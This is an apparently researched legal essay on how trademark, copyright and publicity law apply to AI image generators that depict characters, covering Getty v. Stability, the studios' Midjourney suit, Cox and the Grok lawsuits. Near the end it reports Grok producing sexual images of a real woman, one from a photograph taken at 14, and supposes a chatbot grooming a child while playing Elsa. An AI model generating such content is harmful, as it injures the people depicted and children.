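If a court accepts the argument, character owners would lose their most direct trademark claim against harmful depictions. Blurring claims would probably survive because they depend on whether a mark has become less distinctive, not on whether people think worse of it.

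Goldman assumed in August that Jack Daniel's would go back to the Supreme Court, though he thought it would be "wild" if the justices took the case. By early December 2026, no reports had appeared that the company had asked for a rehearing or petitioned the Court. The usual deadline for a petition was November 2, 90 days after the ruling. But the case may not be over, because a justice can extend that deadline by up to 60 days and a request for rehearing would have delayed it further.

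## Who is liable for the image, and which other laws apply?

The person who sells "Mickey Mouse After Dark" chose the logo and put it on a website, so that person plainly used Disney's mark. It's less clear whether the company whose model generated the pictures also used it. Federal dilution law applies to someone who uses a mark in commerce, and the developer can argue that the software produced what the customer requested. US courts haven't settled the question, and the closest case so far is about watermarks.

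### Getty's watermarks

Getty Images licenses stock photographs and prints its name across the previews. In August 2025 it sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, in California, after dropping a similar suit it had filed in Delaware in 2023. Getty says that Stability trained its models on more than 12 million Getty images without permission, and that the models sometimes produce pictures with a distorted Getty watermark. One Reddit user who asked for a photo of two girls hugging got a watermark they hadn't requested.

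In its *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Complaint* (2025), Stability AI denied using Getty's mark commercially. It argued that it doesn't put the mark on its services or in its advertising, and that a watermark can't influence a purchase because users pay before they see a picture. The second argument seems weak for subscriptions, because customers see plenty of pictures before they decide whether to renew. It would be weaker still for characters, since some people may subscribe because a service draws Elsa well.

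On April 23, 2026, Judge Trina Thompson of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Getty's trademark claims go ahead, including the dilution claims (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). Stability had challenged the dilution claims only by arguing that Getty's mark wasn't famous, so Thompson considered only fame when ruling on them. She thought it plausible that Getty was a household name, citing its eight registered marks, 708,000 customers and 2.8 billion searches a year, but acknowledged that Getty hadn't alleged how many consumers recognize its mark.

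Stability made a "use in commerce" argument against the infringement claims. The order mentions the argument but lets those claims proceed without analyzing it separately. Fraser and Freire (2026), in *Northern District of California Allows Trademark Claims Against AI To Proceed*, conclude that Thompson left the question open but signaled that a developer may not be automatically protected just because a watermark was accidental.

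At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Getty can now gather evidence, but it still has to prove that its mark is famous, that Stability used it and that the watermarks are likely to cause harm. Getty's description of the pictures as "bizarre" and "grotesque" may help it prove harm, since ugly pictures are more likely to damage a reputation. But it may also make it harder to argue that people would think Getty supplied them.

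One other preliminary ruling supports Getty. Getty Images (2026) told Thompson that a federal judge in New York had treated publishers' marks as used in commerce when the AI company Cohere showed them to people using its product for free. A third case won't help, because the news publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft have dropped their dilution claim, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

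### How a watermark differs from Elsa

A watermark identifies who supplied a photograph, so Getty's watermark is a false label when a model puts it on a picture that didn't come from Getty. Elsa is usually the subject of a picture, and her appearance in it doesn't show who made it.

This difference matters because *Dastar* (2003), a Supreme Court decision, limited how far trademark law can be used to control the copying of creative content. Thompson held that *Dastar* didn't block Getty's claim of false origin, because Getty was complaining about its name on Stability's own pictures. A complaint from Disney that a model had drawn Elsa would mainly be about copied content. *Dastar* wasn't a dilution case, so a court might not apply it to tarnishment, but a developer would certainly raise it.

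Users also play different roles. Hardly anyone wants a Getty watermark, but people who get Elsa have usually asked for her, which makes it easier to argue that the user is responsible for the picture. That argument is weaker when the user didn't ask for the character or the harm. For example, the prompt "videogame, plumber" can produce Mario, and Shane Jones said Copilot added gore to harmless requests.

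Whether the developer, and not just the user, uses the mark could decide most tarnishment claims. If only the user does, the exemption for noncommercial use covers the many harmful pictures that people share for free. The exemption is harder to claim if the developer uses the mark too, since the developer sells subscriptions. The developer's clearest risk is its own marketing, because a company that advertises its model with a picture of Elsa has chosen to use her itself.

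An owner can also try to hold the developer responsible for what a user does. In *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), the Supreme Court said a supplier can be liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights* describes the trademark rule as older and potentially broader than the current one for copyright. But in *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the federal appeals court in New York held that eBay had to know about particular fake listings, not just that some sellers offered fakes. Courts have said little about whether any of this applies to tarnishment. If the user's picture is exempt, the developer may have no liability to share.

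### Britain and the European Union

A British court has gone further on responsibility. Getty sued Stability there too, and in November 2025, after a trial, Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court found that some of the watermarks infringed Getty's trademarks. According to the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman's summary of her reasoning, a company infringes a trademark under British law only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and providing the technical means for somebody else to use it is not enough. Smith held that Stability met this test because it had trained the model, could have filtered watermarked pictures out of the training data and offered the model to the public. Users had no real control over when a watermark appeared.

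She called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". They covered some versions of the model and a few images, and she couldn't determine how often watermarks appeared in practice. Sookman finds her view of responsibility controversial because many companies build automated systems and could do more to prevent harm, yet courts haven't always held them liable for it. Her reasoning also applies poorly to characters, because a user who types "Elsa stabs a man" controls both the character and the scene, even if the model supplies the braid and the dress.

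Getty also claimed that the watermarks took unfair advantage of its mark or harmed the mark's distinctive character or repute. Smith dismissed this claim, which is the nearest British equivalent to a US dilution claim. So a court can find a developer responsible for putting a mark in a picture and still reject the claim most like tarnishment.

The British rule comes from EU law, which uses almost the same words. Under Article 9(2)(c) of the EU Trade Mark Regulation, the owner of a mark with a reputation can stop someone from using a similar sign in the course of trade if the use is "detrimental to" the mark's repute and the user has no "due cause". In *L'Oréal v Bellure* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice said that a use harms a mark's repute when it makes the mark less attractive to the public.

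EU law requires only that a significant part of the public for the product know the mark, so the obscure game hero who fails the US test might pass if enough gamers know him. The EU regulation lacks the detailed US exemptions for parody and noncommercial use, so judges decide what counts as due cause for using the mark, and the result for a satirist is harder to predict. Someone who posts a picture privately, with no business purpose, generally isn't acting in the course of trade.

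EU copyright law can also take account of what a character is doing. In *Deckmyn v Vandersteen* (2014), a Flemish nationalist politician handed out calendars with a reworked cover from the comic *Suske en Wiske*. The reworked cover showed the mayor of Ghent throwing coins to people, some of whom were veiled or dark-skinned. The Court of Justice held that EU law protects parody, but that if the drawing carried a discriminatory message, the owners had a legitimate interest in keeping their work from being associated with it. The owner of SpongeBob could make the same argument about an image of the character as Hitler.

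### Copyright in a character

US copyright law gives a character's owner a claim that doesn't depend on fame, reputation or harm. Copyright covers a character as well as the film or comic in which it appears, provided the character is distinctive enough. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about replicas of the Batmobile, the Ninth Circuit set out three requirements:

- The character has physical as well as conceptual qualities.
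- It is recognizable as the same character whenever it appears.
- It is especially distinctive and has some unique elements of expression.

Elsa would easily pass this test, but a generic ice queen wouldn't, because copyright doesn't protect the idea of a queen with magic powers. Five years later, the same court refused to protect the Moodsters, color-coded characters who each stood for an emotion, because their names and appearance had changed too much between versions. A small webcomic artist may therefore have a better claim in copyright than in trademark, as long as the character stays consistent.

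The classic case on harmful context is *Walt Disney Productions v. Air Pirates*. In 1971 a group of underground cartoonists published comics that showed Mickey and Minnie Mouse having sex and taking drugs. The cartoonists called the comics parody, but in 1978 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Disney on copyright because they had copied the characters too closely. Mickey was so well known that they could have evoked him with much less copying. The court sent Disney's trademark claims back for further proceedings.

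Disney won because the cartoonists copied its characters' appearance too closely, though it was presumably angry about the sex and drugs. The same comic might have been lawful with less faithful drawings, and drawings this faithful could have infringed even if they only showed Mickey at a picnic. This approach is a problem for image models because a user who wants to make fun of Mickey will usually get a polished image that copies him as faithfully as the cartoonists did.

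The Supreme Court has since held, in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), that even a commercial parody can be fair use and may borrow the most recognizable part of the original. A court might therefore treat the Air Pirates more gently today. But in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Court stressed that the new work needs a good reason for borrowing. A picture that mocks Disney has such a reason, but the justification is weaker for one that uses Elsa to attract attention to an unrelated joke.

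### The studios against Midjourney

The biggest test of these rules for AI is the studios' lawsuit against the image generator Midjourney. Disney and Universal sued in federal court in Los Angeles in June 2025, and the court later combined their case with one from Warner Bros. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) calls the service "a virtual vending machine" for their characters and includes pictures of Elsa, Shrek, Darth Vader and many others.

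The complaint contains only copyright claims. Its examples include a "battle-damaged Stormtrooper" and a picture titled "Institutionalization of minions", along with many cheerful images. The studios treat them all the same because each shows a character that Midjourney had no license to draw.

The studios mainly argue that Midjourney itself infringes, by copying their works for training and again when it produces pictures. They also argue that Midjourney is liable for what its subscribers do, in case it blames them. The three theories require different evidence.

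| Theory | What the studios must show | How filters matter |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | Midjourney itself copied or displayed the characters | Refusing to add them may help show that the infringement was willful |
| Vicarious infringement | It could control its users' infringement and profited directly from it | Its existing filters are evidence of control |
| Contributory infringement | It meant its users to infringe | A lack of filters is weak evidence by itself |

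Midjourney can defend against a claim of direct infringement by comparing itself to a remote video recorder. In a 2008 case about Cablevision, the federal appeals court in New York held that a customer who pressed "record" made the copy, even though the machine belonged to the cable company. The comparison is imperfect because a Cablevision customer selected a program that a channel was already showing, while a Midjourney customer may type only "Elsa" and get the character's face, dress and braid. The model contributes nearly all of the protected expression, which is a good reason to treat the company as the one copying.

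Randall McCarthy, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, argues that users may change a picture before they use it, and that nobody infringes "before you're done painting". This is probably too generous, because copyright covers making a copy as well as publishing one. An unfinished or private picture of Elsa can infringe unless it is fair use. The article makes a stronger point for Midjourney, which is that the studios may have to argue over each output separately because every one is different, and this would raise their legal costs.

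If the studios win, they can ask for up to $150,000 for each work that Midjourney willfully infringed. Because damages are awarded per work, a million pictures of Elsa copied from one film would bring a single award. For 100 works the maximum would be $15 million, or 5% of the $300 million that the studios allege in their complaint Midjourney took in during 2024. The studios also want a court order that stops Midjourney from offering its image or video service without "appropriate copyright protection measures", and that order could matter more than the money.

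### The fight over *Cox*

In March 2026, the Supreme Court made contributory infringement much harder to prove. It reversed a billion-dollar verdict that record companies had won against Cox, an internet provider that had cut off only a handful of customers despite receiving more than 163,000 infringement notices. Knowing that customers infringe is no longer enough to make a company liable. As Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains, the company must actively encourage infringement or provide a service with no substantial lawful use.

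Midjourney has lawful uses, since people can make pictures of their own inventions. Universal and Disney lost a similar case over Sony's Betamax video recorder in 1984. In July, Midjourney asked the judge to throw out the contributory claim, arguing that nothing showed it had encouraged users to make copyrighted material, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The studios replied that their complaints are full of evidence of intent and that the motion doesn't address vicarious infringement (summarized in MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026)). Midjourney answered in late August that none of this amounted to "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement.

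The studios' best evidence that Midjourney encourages infringement is probably its Explore page, a public gallery that shows users' pictures with the prompts that produced them. The studios allege in their complaint that searching the page for "Princess Elsa" brings up pictures of her, and that the prompts help others make more. A judge could see this as advertising for infringement, or as an ordinary gallery that includes some users' pictures of Elsa.

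Two early rulings suggest possible limits to *Cox*. In one, a judge let a claim against NVIDIA proceed because the company had allegedly given customers scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. The scripts plausibly had no lawful use, even though the larger toolkit had lawful uses. By that reasoning, a LoRA that only draws Elsa is riskier to offer than a general image model. In the other, a photographer said Twitter had ignored more than 100 notices about specific pictures. The judge let his company's claims proceed too, because Cox, unlike Twitter as alleged, had at least tried to discourage infringement.

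The motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Even if Midjourney won the motion completely, it would still face the direct and vicarious claims.

On September 29, a magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must give the studios all the images and videos, including captions, used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. Someone at the company must swear that nothing is missing. The order doesn't mean that Midjourney did anything wrong. But the studios' experts should be able to count how many pictures of Elsa the models were trained on and see how those pictures were captioned, which outsiders can rarely do for a commercial model.

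### Do missing filters count against a developer?

A large part of the studios' case is that filters are available. The studios say in their complaint that Midjourney already blocks some prompts for violence and nudity, and that competitors block copyrighted characters. They propose that Midjourney reject prompts that ask for their characters and screen finished pictures. Disney and Universal had both asked for such measures before suing. By their account, Midjourney told Disney in December 2024 that it was reviewing Disney's letter but never answered it, and never replied to Universal.

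This evidence is most useful for the vicarious claim, which depends on control. A company that can block nude images can't easily argue that it has no influence over what its users make. Most of the commercial services that Hoag and colleagues tested in 2026 still let many descriptions of characters through, so the task is harder than the studios suggest when they call the measures "simple" and "readily available".

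The evidence supports the contributory claim less strongly. In *Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software, the Supreme Court treated the lack of a filter as one sign of bad intent. But it added that the lack of a filter couldn't be enough by itself if the product had substantial lawful uses, a limit that *Cox* makes more important.

A company that hosts its own model has control over it with or without a filter. The worry that building a filter would prove control, and so make the company easier to sue, is therefore a poor reason to go without one. That worry makes more sense for developers of downloadable models, who can truthfully say that they don't control what happens on someone else's machine.

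### Fair use and old characters

Midjourney's overall defense is fair use, which courts judge by the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. Midjourney has asked for information about how the studios themselves use AI. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports its argument that if the studios also train on other people's work, this shows that the industry considers training fair. A ruling in mid-June refused the request, and Midjourney asked for a review.

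Fair use of training data wouldn't necessarily excuse the pictures a model generates. A court could allow training on *Frozen* and still find that selling subscribers new pictures of Elsa competes with Disney's licensing. Disney's deals with OpenAI and TikTok help its case because they are evidence that a market for such licenses exists.

Copyright also expires. The Mickey Mouse of *Steamboat Willie* (1928) entered the US public domain on January 1, 2024, so anyone may now draw that version, including in an adult comic, without infringing Disney's US copyright. Features that Disney added later remain protected until those later works' copyrights expire. Winnie-the-Pooh entered the US public domain in 2022, and the film *Winnie-the-Pooh: Blood and Honey* soon portrayed him as a killer. Elsa should enter it in 2109. Other countries calculate the term differently, so a character can be free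 to use in the United States but protected elsewhere.

A filter that blocks the name "Mickey Mouse" will therefore refuse some lawful requests. But a model asked for the 1928 Mickey may well add details from later cartoons, since its training data probably contains far more of those. A service could check for this by comparing the output with reference pictures of the early version.

Mickey also remains a trademark, so the name "Mickey Mouse After Dark" would risk a trademark claim even if the logo used the 1928 version of the character. Judges will probably be wary of extending that protection too far, because the Supreme Court warned in *Dastar* against using trademark law as a substitute for an expired copyright.

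### When the character is a real person

Real people have rights that fictional characters lack. Many US states recognize a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name or likeness. Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act also covers tools whose main purpose is to imitate a particular person's voice or likeness without permission.

Some pictures involve both kinds of right, because an actor's face can be part of a character. In *Wendt v. Host* (1997), two actors from the sitcom *Cheers* sued Host over robots that resembled their characters, Norm and Cliff. Host had a license from the studio that owned the characters, but the Ninth Circuit still let the actors take their case to trial. Similarly, a license for Iron Man might not permit pictures with Robert Downey Jr.'s face.

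The Take It Down Act, a federal law from 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law doesn't cover fictional characters such as Elsa, and it regulates publishing images more than generating them. Another federal law, on obscene pictures of children, covers drawings and cartoons even when the child doesn't exist, so a sexual picture of a child character can be a crime whether or not the character's owner objects.

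The lawsuits over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, are testing whether a developer is liable for making such images. In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York. She said Grok had made sexual images of her at users' request, including one from a photograph taken when she was 14. Other people have filed proposed class actions. St. Clair's suit treats Grok as an unsafely designed product, so it focuses on the safeguards xAI left out rather than on the user's prompt. If courts accept that theory for real people, a parent might use it to sue a company whose chatbot groomed a child while playing Elsa. The theory would help Disney much less, because product liability law mainly covers injuries to people, not damage to a brand's reputation.

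### What the law gives developers reason to build

Copyright gives a developer the strongest reason to block characters by default. Direct infringement doesn't require knowledge or bad intent, so removing Elsa after Disney complains doesn't erase any liability for infringing pictures already generated. If US courts decide that the developer makes those pictures, waiting for a complaint before blocking a character will be risky.

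Notice matters more when the user is the infringer. *Cox* weakened the duty to act on copyright complaints, but the Twitter ruling suggests that ignoring them completely is still risky. Trademark law is another reason to respond, because a letter with particular examples gives the recipient the specific knowledge that eBay lacked. Fraser and Freire also think that doing nothing after learning of a problem may strengthen an owner's case. A useful response has to cover the character's design as well as the picture in the letter, since a model can generate a new picture of Elsa in seconds.

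A company that logs the prompt, any rewriting of it and the resulting image could show whether the user asked for a stabbing or the model added it. It could also show how often its filter worked and how quickly it responded to complaints. But the character's owner can demand the logs in a lawsuit and use them to count the harmful pictures. The logs also contain users' private requests, so the company has reason to limit how long it keeps them.

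None of these US laws gives a developer much reason to block only the combination of Elsa and a stabbing. Tarnishment law comes closest, but owners will find it hard to win tarnishment claims. Such a rule is more likely to come from a license that forbids showing Elsa holding a knife.
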